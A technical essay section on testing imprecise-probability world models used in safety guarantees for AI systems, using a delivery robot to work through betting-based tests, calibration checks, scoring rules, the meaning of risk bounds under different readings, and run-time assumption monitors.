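Even the vacuous set, the interval [0, 1], can be refuted on the fixed-member reading. The step-by-step reading lets the probability take any value in that interval at each step, so no log can refute it. The fixed-member reading still claims that one unknown p governs every step, which excludes drift and alternation. Widening the interval therefore does not protect the assumption that p is constant.

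### What no log can show

A brief departure from the interval leaves too little evidence to detect it reliably. Suppose the first pedestrian steps out with certainty under one law and with probability 0.7 under a second, and the laws agree afterwards, with every later probability inside the interval. No set of logs is more than 1/0.7 times as probable under the first law as under the second. A test that rejects the second law at most 5% of the time when it is true therefore rejects it at most 7.1% of the time when the first law is true. With eight such steps this limit rises to 87%, and with nine it exceeds 100% and no longer constrains the test.

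Ramdas and colleagues give the corresponding example for a constant p, where the first coin has a different bias from all the others. They also point out that no test is certain to detect a single change of rate, because the observations before the change may happen to look like those after it. This becomes less likely as the stretch before the change gets longer.

Repetition helps if the engineer knows which periods to test. A rush hour with 30 pedestrians who step out with probability 0.8 yields about 0.8 nats on average, which is far from enough. If this pattern recurs every day and Sceptic bets only during rush hours, four days will usually bring her capital close to 20. If she spreads her bets over the whole day, she may never reach that level.

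If Sceptic refutes the claim that the probability is in [0.3, 0.7] at every step, she has evidence that it was outside the interval at some step, but not that it was outside often or is outside now. The same limit applies to an example in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026), the hypothesis that an event has at least a certain probability at every step, given the past. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't show that the event's probability is below that bound at every step.

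A capital that stays below 20 is not evidence that the interval is right. Positive evidence requires refuting the opposite hypothesis, which is the purpose of equivalence testing. Koobs and Koning describe a version that runs one e-process against values at or below the lower limit and another against values at or above the upper limit, then takes the smaller of the two. On the fixed-member reading, a steady frequency of 0.5 can refute both p ≤ 0.3 and p ≥ 0.7 after about 35 observations. The log with 310 ones in 1,000 trials yields at most 0.24 nats against p ≤ 0.3, so it neither refutes nor confirms the interval.

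No similar confirmation exists for the step-by-step reading. That reading is false if the probability leaves the interval at any step, even if it does so only once or only after the log has ended. A law that keeps p at 0.5 until today and moves it to 0.9 tomorrow gives today's log the same probability as one that keeps it at 0.5 forever. The engineer can keep Sceptic betting while the robot is in service, but she can raise the alarm only after enough pedestrians have stepped out.

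## Testing sets that differ from situation to situation

So far, Sceptic has bet against the same interval, [0.3, 0.7], at every encounter. In practice, a world model returns a different set for each state and action. The delivery robot might get [0.1, 0.2] for an adult waiting at a quiet crossing and [0.8, 0.9] for children leaving a school. Many of the situations it encounters, such as a child chasing a dog across a wet road at dusk, will occur only once.

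### One outcome per situation

A single outcome is very weak evidence about whether the true distribution is in the set. If the interval for the probability that a pedestrian steps out is [0.1, 0.2] and the pedestrian does step out, a test with a 5% error rate can't reject the interval, because the outcome could have had a probability as high as 0.2. The test could reject an interval after this one outcome only if the interval's upper end were at most 0.05.

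Collecting more situations doesn't make it possible to check each interval individually. Suppose the model gives the interval [0.3, 0.7] for the probability of a 1 in each of 1,000 situations that occur once. In one world, that probability is always 0.5. In another, it was set in advance to 0 or 1 by a separate hidden flip of a fair coin for each situation. Every interval is right in the first world and wrong in the second, but each possible log of outcomes has the same probability in both, so no test of the outcomes can tell the two worlds apart. Even in the second world, the intervals are right about the probability of a 1 given only the past outcomes, which is the most such a test can check.

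Sceptic can, however, test many different intervals together. Before each encounter she buys or sells tickets at the prices set by that encounter's interval, and she carries her capital over to the next. Her capital is still a test supermartingale, so reaching 20 refutes the claim that all the intervals were right, though it doesn't show which were wrong.

### Counting events

Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines a simpler check. Suppose forecast i has lower probability lᵢ and upper probability uᵢ, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The forecasts are imprecisely calibrated if

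l₁ + … + lₙ ≤ y₁ + … + yₙ ≤ u₁ + … + uₙ.

This condition concerns only counts. Höltgen argues that there are no true probabilities to discover, and the definition presupposes none of the three readings.

Bad forecasts can easily meet this condition. Suppose the robot's model gives [0.1, 0.2] in 100 cases and [0.8, 0.9] in another 100, while the true probability is 0.5 in all of them. The lower probabilities add up to 90 and the upper ones to 110. About 100 pedestrians step out, so the forecasts pass with a probability of about 86%, although every interval is wrong. Sceptic would detect the error much sooner. If she buys tickets at 0.20 in the first group and bets as though the probability were 0.5, she gains about 0.22 nats per case on average, and her capital reaches 20 after about 14 cases.

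Correct forecasts can also fail the test. If the true probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, the expected number of events equals the upper limit of 110, and the count exceeds that limit by chance about 46% of the time. Widening every interval by 0.05 at each end reduces this to about 2%. Höltgen suggests such a margin for turning precise forecasts into intervals, and notes that the margin can shrink as the number of cases grows.

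### Groups and features chosen in advance

Counting events separately in groups exposes errors that would otherwise cancel out. In the example, about 50 pedestrians step out in the first group, where the model's range is 10 to 20.

Höltgen's account helps us decide which groups matter. If forecasts are imprecisely calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes, they give a correct range for the total harm. If every step-out delays the robot by one minute, the pooled count is enough, because the total delay is between 90 and 110 minutes. But suppose the first 100 cases are on a fast road, where a step-out does ten times as much harm. The model then predicts a total of 180 to 290 units of harm, but the actual total is about 550.

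The engineer has to choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, because afterwards anyone can pick out the cases in which a pedestrian stepped out and find a frequency of 100%. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the model is correct for 100 groups, about five of them will fail a 5% test by chance. Sceptic can allow for this by dividing her capital. If she splits it equally among 20 groups, the account for the first group has to grow by a factor of 400 instead of 20, which takes about 27 cases instead of 14. That increase is modest, but the groups can't be arbitrarily fine. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 groups, so a log of 1,000 cases has less than one case per group on average.

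Sceptic can also bet on features without forming groups. Antonov, Pibernik and colleagues (2026), in *Bet on Features*, do this for quantile forecasts, where each forecast is a number that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability. Before each outcome, their bettor sees features such as the day of the week, and she learns from past data how much weight to give each one. They audited sales forecasts for Rossmann stores from Chronos-2, a widely used forecasting model. For the middle quantiles, audits without these features rarely rejected the forecasts. Audits that included promotions and Saturdays found clear errors, and the learned weights show which feature exposed them.

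These forecasts were precise, but the same method works for intervals if the bettor has to bet at the interval's prices. Antonov and colleagues also prove that an audit with too few features is still valid but may be unable to detect a given error. For example, if a robot's log doesn't record whether it was dark, an auditor can't use it to find out that the intervals fail only at night.

### Checking membership directly

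In machine learning, a credal predictor learns to map an input, such as an image, to a set of distributions over the possible labels. The most direct way to evaluate it is to check whether the set contains the true label distribution for that input. This requires many labels for the same input, which usually come from several human annotators.

CIFAR-10H, a common test set, has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. If 30 people label a photograph "cat" and 21 label it "dog", the reference distribution gives "cat" a probability of 0.59. Coverage is the share of inputs whose reference distribution lies in the predicted set.

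Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors*, also use label distributions to build the sets. They train a model on part of the data and use the rest to adjust the size of the sets, so that a new label distribution falls inside with high probability. That probability is an average over inputs, so sets with 95% coverage could miss the label distribution in all the rare situations where the robot is in danger.

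Without this adjustment, coverage can be very low. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, compared three credal predictors on three image datasets with several annotators per image. Credal ensembling forms a set from the predictions of several neural networks. The relative-likelihood method looks for networks that fit the training data less well than the best one but still plausibly. A third method, the credal wrapper, gave results close to those of credal ensembling. In this table, the reference distribution counts as covered if every label's probability lies within its predicted interval:

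| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Average width of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | Credal ensembling | 3.6% | 0.12 |
| MiceBone | Relative likelihood | 4.5% | 0.16 |
| QualityMRI | Credal ensembling | 26.7% | 0.13 |
| QualityMRI | Relative likelihood | 83.3% | 0.67 |
| Synthetic | Credal ensembling | 30.5% | 0.12 |
| Synthetic | Relative likelihood | 8.4% | 0.09 |

Noise in the annotators' votes may explain part of the missing coverage. If the true share is 0.5 and the interval is centred on it with a width of 0.12, the share observed in 51 votes falls outside the interval about 40% of the time. Even so, sets that miss the reference distribution for most inputs are not a sound basis for a safety guarantee.

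Most datasets have only one label per input. For these, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (*Efficient Credal Prediction Through Decalibration*, 2026) train a random forest, treat its predictions as the true distributions, and draw new labels from them. They then check whether a second model's sets contain the forest's predictions. This measures how well the method recovers known distributions, but not whether its sets contain the distributions that generated the original labels.

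Membership checks rely on the fixed-member reading, applied to each input separately. Under this reading, each input has one label distribution, and all its annotators sample from it. A robot can't meet the same pedestrian 51 times under identical conditions except in a simulator, where the check would compare the model with the simulator.

Some of these sets were also built for a different reading. Decalibration starts from one trained model and shifts its output for each label up or down until the training data become only α times as probable as under the best fit, which is a version of the sensitivity reading. The coverage check treats the resulting set as a claim to contain the truth, but the construction doesn't guarantee that it does.

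### Calibration tests for learned sets

With one label per input, researchers test calibration instead. A precise predictor is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given forecast, the labels occur with the forecast frequencies. Mortier, Bengs and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets*, call a set of predictors calibrated if some weighted average of them is calibrated. Their test has three steps:

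1. Choose weights at random, draw artificial labels from the resulting average, and record its calibration error. Repeating this 100 times shows how large the error can be by chance.
2. On the real labels, search for the weights that give the smallest calibration error.
3. Reject the set if even this error is larger than 95% of the errors from the first step.

They applied the test to ten deep ensembles on six datasets. Each ensemble consisted of ten networks trained from different starting points. The test rejected one ensemble when it checked only the probability of the predicted label, and six when it checked the probabilities of all labels. A set can also pass because of an average that is less accurate than the plain one. In one ensemble, the plain average of the networks was right 83% of the time but badly calibrated. The best-calibrated average, which allowed the set to pass, was right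 only 76% of the time.

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, let the weights depend on the input, because different networks may be better on different images. A separate network learns the weights on one part of the data, and the test uses another part. They tested 12 sets of predictions for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 labels, with two measures of calibration error. The test rejected calibration in 4 of 12 cases on CIFAR-10 and 8 of 12 on CIFAR-100.

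The choice of error measure mattered as much as the dataset, with four rejections under one measure and eight under the other. Letting the weights vary instead of using the plain average changed none of the 24 test verdicts. Calibration also had little to do with accuracy. One set with 51% accuracy passed under both measures, while another with 90% accuracy failed under both.

If no calibrated average exists, the set can't contain the true distribution for every input. A rejection is slightly weaker evidence than proof that no such average exists, because the network that learns the weights may fail to find one. In some simulations by Jürgens and colleagues, the test rejected calibrated sets more often than its stated error rate.

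A model can pass this test even if its intervals never contain the true probability. Suppose pedestrians never step out by day and always do at night, and the robot meets equally many at both times. A forecast of 0.5 for everyone is calibrated, so a model that always returns [0.4, 0.6] passes, even though the true probability is always 0 or 1. Jürgens and colleagues use a similar example to show that a set containing every forecast from 0 to 1 contains several calibrated predictors, only one of which gives the true probabilities.

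Both tests assume that the cases are i.i.d. and that the label distribution for a given input never changes, so they presuppose the fixed-member reading for each input. If identical-looking crossings can have different probabilities on different days, these tests may not be valid, though Sceptic's bets still are.

### Credal two-sample tests

An ordinary two-sample test uses one sample from each of two sources to test whether both follow the same distribution. In *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Chau, Schrab and colleagues (2024) extend this to credal sets. The inclusion test checks whether one credal set lies inside another, the equality test whether two sets are the same, and the plausibility test whether they share at least one distribution.

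For the robot, logs from several old towns could define one set and logs from several new towns another. A failed inclusion test would be evidence that some new town is outside the range of the old ones. A failed plausibility test would be more serious, because no single distribution would be compatible with both sets. Chau and colleagues also suggest using inclusion to compare how uncertain two sets are, since researchers disagree about how to measure a set's uncertainty with a single number.

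These tests need a reasonably large sample from each distribution, as Jürgens and colleagues point out, so they do not help with situations that occur once. They suit the intermediate case of one choice per environment.

### Coverage and width

The vacuous set contains every distribution and allows any number of events from 0 to n, so it passes the count, the membership checks and the calibration tests. Sceptic's bets can't refute it either. An evaluation that rewarded only passing would therefore favour models that predict nothing.

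For this reason, researchers report efficiency alongside coverage. Efficiency is 1 minus the average interval width over all labels and inputs. The relative-likelihood method covered 83% of the QualityMRI images, but its intervals were 0.67 wide on average. Decalibration lets the user choose the balance between coverage and efficiency, because lowering α widens each interval or leaves it unchanged. On CIFAR-10, its sets were narrower than the relative-likelihood method's at the same high coverage.

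Average width is a poor measure for safety. Suppose a model assigns probability 0 to eight of ten labels and the interval [0, 1] to each of the other two. The average width is 0.2 and the efficiency is 0.8. If only those two labels were listed, the efficiency would be 0, although the uncertainty about which is correct would be the same. Safety also requires the robot's upper probability of harm to be low, and raising the lower probability narrows the interval without making the robot safer. If the specification allows a probability of 0.01, the interval [0, 0.01] is as good as [0.009, 0.01].

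An engineer could instead choose, from the models that pass, the one for which the verifier computes the lowest bound. That model then needs another test on new data, because when many candidates are tested, one may pass by luck.

### Scoring an imprecise forecast

A scoring rule combines accuracy and informativeness by giving each forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, is a strictly proper rule for precise forecasts.

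The obvious ways to extend squared error to intervals fail. If the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome to the nearest point of the interval, the interval [0, 1] always gets a penalty of zero. If it is the squared distance to the furthest point, widening an interval never reduces the penalty, so every forecaster does best with a single number.

Penalizing width doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome to the nearest point in the reported interval, plus 0.3 times the interval's width. A forecaster who is certain that the probability is 0.5 then does best by reporting [0.3, 0.7]. A forecaster who believes only that the probability lies in [0.3, 0.7], and judges reports by their worst-case expected penalty, makes the same report, so nobody can tell from the report which belief the forecaster holds.

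This is an instance of the impossibility result that Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane published in 2012. For a yes-or-no event, a scoring rule gives each report one penalty if the event happens and another if it does not. If the rule is continuous and strictly proper for precise forecasts, plotting these pairs of penalties for every forecast from 0 to 1 gives a curve. If an interval's pair is on or above the curve, some precise forecast does at least as well whether or not the event happens, so the interval is never the only best report. If the pair is below the curve, someone with a precise belief can expect a lower penalty from reporting the interval than from reporting that belief.

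The same problem affects training, because a training loss also scores each forecast with a single number. If the loss depends only on the forecast and the outcome, the width of a learned interval may reflect the designer's penalty for width more than the evidence.

Randomising the score partly solves the problem. After receiving the report [a, b], the user draws a weight w at random, computes the precise forecast (1 − w)a + wb, and applies the Brier score to it. If the forecaster resolves their own uncertainty with the same weight, the honest interval is the best report for every w. No other interval is best for two different weights, because two weighted averages determine both ends. But this depends on the forecaster accepting the user's weights. A forecaster who believes [0.3, 0.7] and judges by the worst case would report exactly 0.5, which guarantees an expected penalty of 0.25, and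 the user would not learn that the forecaster was uncertain about the probability.

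## What the safety guarantee says under each reading

A developer who has chosen a set and run the verifier still has to put the result into words. Suppose the delivery robot is about to start a mission of 1,000 steps, and the probability of an incident at each step lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001. If the steps are independent and share one probability p, the probability of at least one incident is

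1 − (1 − p)^1000,

which runs from about 1.0% to 9.5%. The upper bound is also 9.5% if p may change at every step, since an extra incident can never make a mission safe. The difference appears once the developer wants to use experience. Suppose the robot has already completed 100,000 steps without an incident.

### Three sentences a developer may assert

- Fixed-member reading: "Every step, in the test log and in the coming mission, has the same probability of an incident, no step affects another, and this probability is at most 0.0001. If all of that is true, the probability of an incident during the mission is at most 9.5%. A method that gives a correct limit for at least 95% of logs puts it at no more than 3.0%."
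- Step-by-step reading: "At every step of the mission, whatever has happened before, the probability of an incident is at most 0.0001. If that is true, the probability of an incident during the mission is at most 9.5%. The test log does not lower this figure."
- Sensitivity reading: "Our base model has independent steps, each with an incident probability of 0.00004, which gives the mission a risk of 3.9%. Changing the step probability to anything between 0.00001 and 0.0001, and nothing else, gives a risk between 1.0% and 9.5%. We do not claim that the true risk lies in that range."

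All three also assume that the specification covers the harm people care about, that the verifier made no mistake, and that the robot in service is the one it checked. (The Bayesian harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues need the true theory to be among the candidates as well.)

The 3.0% comes from ruling out every p for which an incident-free log of this length has a probability below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.00003, so the risk over 1,000 steps is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or about 3.0%. This method wrongly rules out the true p for at most 5% of logs. If this log is one of them, the 9.5% bound still holds, provided the original interval is right.

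A log supports strong claims only about missions much shorter than the log. For a mission of another 100,000 steps, the same method gives a limit of 95% on the probability of an incident, which is too high to be useful. Lowering the limit for 1,000 steps to 1% would take about 300,000 steps without an incident.

The log also casts doubt on the sensitivity sentence, because the base model gives 100,000 steps without an incident a probability of only 1.8%. The data therefore refute the base model, and the analyst should choose a new one before anyone quotes the 3.9%.

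Many engineers would report a Bayesian average instead. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a common version that uses a uniform prior over p, and calls this prior "generally conservative" because its mean is 1/2. With this prior, the average risk for the mission after the clean log is about 1.0%. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that with few or no failures, a uniform prior may introduce "dangerously optimistic bias". The warning seems more relevant here, because the same posterior leaves a 5% chance that the risk exceeds 3.0%, which the average alone doesn't show.

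If an incident occurs and engineers fix its cause, they may want to discard the log and start a new one. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes and assume the fix changed nothing. With the uniform prior, one incident in the log doubles the average risk to about 2.0%.

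### What the weaker assumption costs

Every fixed-member law is also a step-by-step law, so a bound that the verifier proves for every step-by-step choice also holds if p never changes. But a bound that assumes p never changes can fail if it does. Suppose p was 0.00001 throughout the log and is 0.0001 throughout the mission, perhaps because the robot has moved to a busier district. Both values are in the interval. The log then has a 37% chance of containing no incident, and whenever that happens, the developer announces a limit of 3.0% for a mission whose true risk is 9.5%. The method therefore fails at least 37% of the time, although it was supposed to fail at most 5% of the time.

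In this example, both readings start at 9.5%, so the weaker assumption makes no difference until the log arrives. Under that assumption, the developer then can't claim the drop to 3.0%. For the robot that predicts what each pedestrian will do, the readings differ from the start, because the upper bound on the probability of a mistake is 0.70 with adaptive choice and 0.50 with a fixed member.

Under the step-by-step reading, the clean log still provides information, but only about the past. By Ville's inequality, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the step probabilities in the log added up to at most about 3.0, an average of 0.00003 per step. Up to 22,000 of those steps could still have had a probability of 0.0001, and all 1,000 steps of the mission could have that probability too.

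Incident-free operation can refute the interval without improving the bound. After about 300,000 steps without an incident, a probability of at least 0.00001 at every step is no longer believable on either reading. The developer should then lower the bottom of the interval, but on the step-by-step reading the top stays at 0.0001, so the bound stays at 9.5%.

An assessor can use the log without assuming that nothing changes. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in autumn and winter and will now drive in spring and summer. The assessor states a probability φ that the new season is at least as safe as the old one, and Bayesian inference combines this with the failure-free runs from both. As a rough check, if φ is 0.9 and the assessor also treats the 95% as a probability, the 3.0% limit holds in the new season with probability at least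 0.85. This makes the assumption about change explicit, but someone still has to justify the 0.9.

### Doubts about independence

The fixed-member sentence also requires that no step affects another, and doubts about this can eventually lower confidence even when every test succeeds. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which an assessor states only a few prior beliefs and the method finds the prior that fits them and gives the lowest confidence. With independent tests, confidence that the system meets its limit approaches certainty as failure-free tests accumulate. When the assessor doubts independence, conservative confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero.

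For example, suppose an assessor gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that steps are independent and each has a 0.00004 chance of an incident, which meets the limit of 0.0001. The other 10% goes to the hypothesis that the robot may have a hidden defect that affects every step alike, so that with probability 0.001 every step is an incident and otherwise none is. Each step then has an incident probability of 0.001, which breaks the limit. The clean log has a probability of 1.8% under the first hypothesis and 99.9% under the second, so the assessor's confidence that the robot meets the limit falls from 90% to about 14%.

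The mission has nevertheless become safer. A robot of the second kind that has survived one step will never have an incident, so the risk over the next 1,000 steps falls from 3.5% to 0.6%. A developer should therefore bound the mission's risk given the log, which is what people care about, instead of the long-run failure probability. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that the decline does not occur if the assessor gives some probability to software with no faults. An endless clean log is at least as likely with such software as with any hidden defect.

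### A model that may be wrong at any step

So far, this section has assumed that the interval is right. Dalrymple and colleagues show in a footnote how the guarantee could account for doubts about the world model itself. If a policy is proven to meet its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, they conclude that the policy meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this bound is about 0.37.

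"Wrong with probability at most ε per step" can also mean several things. If the bound holds at each step given that the model has been right so far, multiplying the conditional probabilities gives a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n that n steps pass without error, even if the steps are not independent. If a single flaw, with probability 0.001, would make the model wrong throughout, the probability of a mission without error is 0.999. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps goes wrong, and each is equally likely to be that step, every step still has an error probability of 0.001, but an error is certain. The developer has to specify which of these ε describes, because the probability of a mission without error can be anything from 0 to 0.999.

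Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, had already proved a rigorous version for Markov chains. Suppose two chains can match each other's moves to within ε at every step, from every pair of states they can reach together. Then the probabilities they give to any event over k steps differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, which is the smallest bound that holds in general and is never more than kε.

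An average error measured on test data does not satisfy this condition. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor and then finds a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its training data doesn't include the forklifts there. A robot seeking high rewards may go exactly where its model is wrong, so the model's error rate on the mission can be much higher than on the logged data.

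Both kinds of uncertainty can be combined. If the model governs each step with probability 0.999, and anything may happen otherwise, the probability of a safe mission is at least 0.37 × 0.905, or about 0.33. The upper bound on the probability of an incident rises from 9.5% to 67%. To keep the model's errors from adding more than about one percentage point to that bound, ε has to be around 0.00001, which few people could defend for a model of human behaviour.

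### Which reading the argument needs

An argument from past performance requires the probability to be the same in the future as it was in the past. For software, *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems* describes this condition as "a frozen system in an unchanging environment". If an AI system gets an update every month, its log would have to start again each month, unless the developer could show that the update cannot raise the risk.

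Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point with a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. They say its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions, but that human drivers might behave more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. Even if drivers don't change their behavior, "probably" is a modest claim. At a rate of exactly one failure per million miles, a car has a 37% chance of covering a million miles safely, so the claim has 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is about three per million miles.

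Sharing a probability over time is also different from sharing it between situations. Suppose the log covers ten kinds of crossing, with 10,000 steps at each, and each kind has its own fixed p. To get all ten limits right with 95% confidence, the usual method allows each a 0.5% chance of error. The limit for each crossing is then about 0.0005, which is above the original 0.0001, so the log has narrowed nothing. If all ten share one p, the developer can pool the steps and gets 0.00003. (With separate probabilities, the 3.0% limit still holds for a mission that visits the crossings in the same proportions as the log.)

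*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for Markov decision processes. The samples are i.i.d. and all come from one unknown setting of the parameters. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy does at least as well in reality as in the worst case of the learned set. The result does not cover parameters that change after data collection.

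Some safety arguments don't rely on past performance. If the robot moves so slowly that physics limits the chance of a serious collision at every step, whatever the pedestrians do, the step-by-step reading is enough. Choosing between two designs may need only the sensitivity reading, which is weaker still. If new braking software lowers the mission risk for every p in the range, the developer can prefer it without claiming to know where p lies.

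The step-by-step sentence seems the right default for a system whose surroundings react to it. The developer can add the fixed-member sentence for parts of the system where there is evidence that nothing changes.

### What a run-time alarm means

A proof made before deployment does not establish that its assumptions about the environment hold. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore adds a monitor that checks those assumptions while the system runs. The paper also verifies the monitor before deployment, because software between the sensors and the program may change the form of the inputs, and an alarm should still correspond to a real violation.

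What an alarm implies depends on which assumption the monitor tests. The cases follow the order of refutation in the tests above:

| Alarm | What lapses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| The probability has changed, but within the interval | The 3.0% limit from the log | The 9.5% bound, if evidence other than the log supports 0.0001 |
| The probability has exceeded the interval | Both the 3.0% and the 9.5% | Only guarantees with weaker assumptions, such as those for a backup system |
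| The base model fits badly | The 3.9% estimate | The calculation of the range, which no longer describes a credible model |

A monitor that waits for incidents is too slow. Suppose the incident probability rises to 0.001, ten times the upper limit. Even if Sceptic knows the new rate and starts betting as soon as it changes, she needs about 2,100 steps to reach a capital of 20, and the robot will have had about two incidents by then. Monitoring near misses is faster. If the model limits their probability to 0.01 per step and the true probability rises to 0.1, she needs about 21 steps, during which the risk of an incident is about 2%. This works only if near misses rise along with incidents, which is another assumption the developer has to defend.

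No monitor can reliably detect very small errors. In Bian and Abate's setting, an observer who sees one run of k steps and guesses which of two chains produced it is right with probability at most ½ + ½[1 − (1 − ε)^k]. With ε = 0.00001 and k = 1,000, this bound is 50.5%. But an error this small also changes the probability of an incident in those 1,000 steps by at most one percentage point, so missing it does little harm within a single mission.

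Dalrymple and colleagues want a backup that brings the system to a safe state after an alarm, because shutting down the controller of a moving car, for example, would be dangerous. The backup can have a more limited specification and a world model that assumes less. Suppose it needs 20 steps to park the robot, and its model allows an incident probability of up to 0.001 at each step. The risk while parking is then at most 2.0%, even though the 9.5% guarantee has lapsed. Ammann's programme thesis envisages certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup together, which would give a single risk bound for the whole system.

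An alarm may also concern only part of the model. In Delgrange's warehouse, the verifier could mark the shortcut as uncertified, and the robot could keep using the main corridor under the old guarantee. Delgrange proposes treating verification as continuous calibration, in which a shrinking safety margin triggers more data collection or a model revision. This is still a research agenda, however, and each revision would need its own proof before the robot could rely on it.

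A guarantee usually has several assumptions, each with its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) studies how to combine the monitors' confidence, mostly for assumptions that are conditionally independent. If ten assumptions each hold with probability 0.95, all ten hold with probability 0.60 if they are independent, but that probability could be as low as 0.50 if nothing is known about how they are related. The engineer therefore faces the same question about dependence again, this time among the assumptions themselves.

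### Loose bounds and mixed models

Critics object that a worst-case bound soon becomes too loose to use. At 0.0001 per step, the upper bound is 63% for 10,000 steps and above 99.99% for 100,000. Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson call policies built for such worst cases very conservative, especially with large rectangular sets, in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024). They argue that many applications only need protection against conditions that stay the same during a run. For example, an aircraft may have any of several masses or shapes, but these do not change from one second to the next.

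Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless it passes verification again. This keeps the limit in each guarantee small, but ten missions with a limit of 9.5% each still have a combined limit of 63%. Repeating the same proof between missions would not reduce that total, though an inspection or a new measurement would if it lowered the limit for the next mission.

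One model can use different readings for different parts of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues propose stronger models for engineered parts, such as sensors, and weaker ones for social behaviour. A developer might treat a car's brake failure probability as fixed but let pedestrians behave differently at each step.

Suppose the brakes cause an incident with an unknown constant probability b of up to 0.00008 per step, and pedestrians add a probability that may change at any time but never exceeds 0.00002. Together they can reach 0.0001, so the bound for the mission starts at 9.5%. From the clean log, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that b is at most 0.00003, whatever the pedestrians did. Adding the full 0.00002 for future pedestrians gives 0.00005 per step, or 4.9% for the mission. The developer keeps much of the benefit of the clean log, and the bound still holds if pedestrians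 change their behaviour within the stated limit.

Epstein and Schneider built a general model of this kind in their 2007 paper. In one example, an urn holds five balls. A coin toss fixes the colour of one ball for good, while a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw and must include at least one black and one white. At first the probability of black can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Learning that the fixed ball is black narrows this to 0.4 to 0.8, but no number of draws will narrow it further. The colour may be hard to learn, since a long-run frequency of 0.5 is possible with either one.

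When parameters are fixed, data from one situation can also be informative about another. Schnitzer and colleagues describe a Mars rover that communicates over two channels with unknown but constant reliabilities. At each position, the chance of success is a known weighted average of the two. If the data show that one channel works at least 80% of the time and the other at least 90%, the success rate is at least 85% at any position that weights them equally, even one the rover has never visited. To keep the calculation manageable, they enclose the exact set of plausible models in larger, simpler sets, which loosens the guarantee.

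*Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) combines two layers of uncertainty, which suits robots that will enter many towns. Each town is an environment with fixed parameters drawn from an unknown distribution, and the learner knows each sampled environment only through intervals. The guarantee limits the risk that a policy misses its performance level in a new environment. It is less pessimistic than planning for the worst town, but it requires new towns to come from the same distribution as the sampled ones, so it again assumes constancy, here in the distribution over towns.

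The builder of a mixed model must decide in advance what stays fixed. Epstein and Schneider acknowledge that their model takes this division as given. Physical parts can change too. If brake wear could double b between the log and the mission, the developer would have to allow 0.00006 for the brakes, and the bound would rise from 4.9% to 7.7%.
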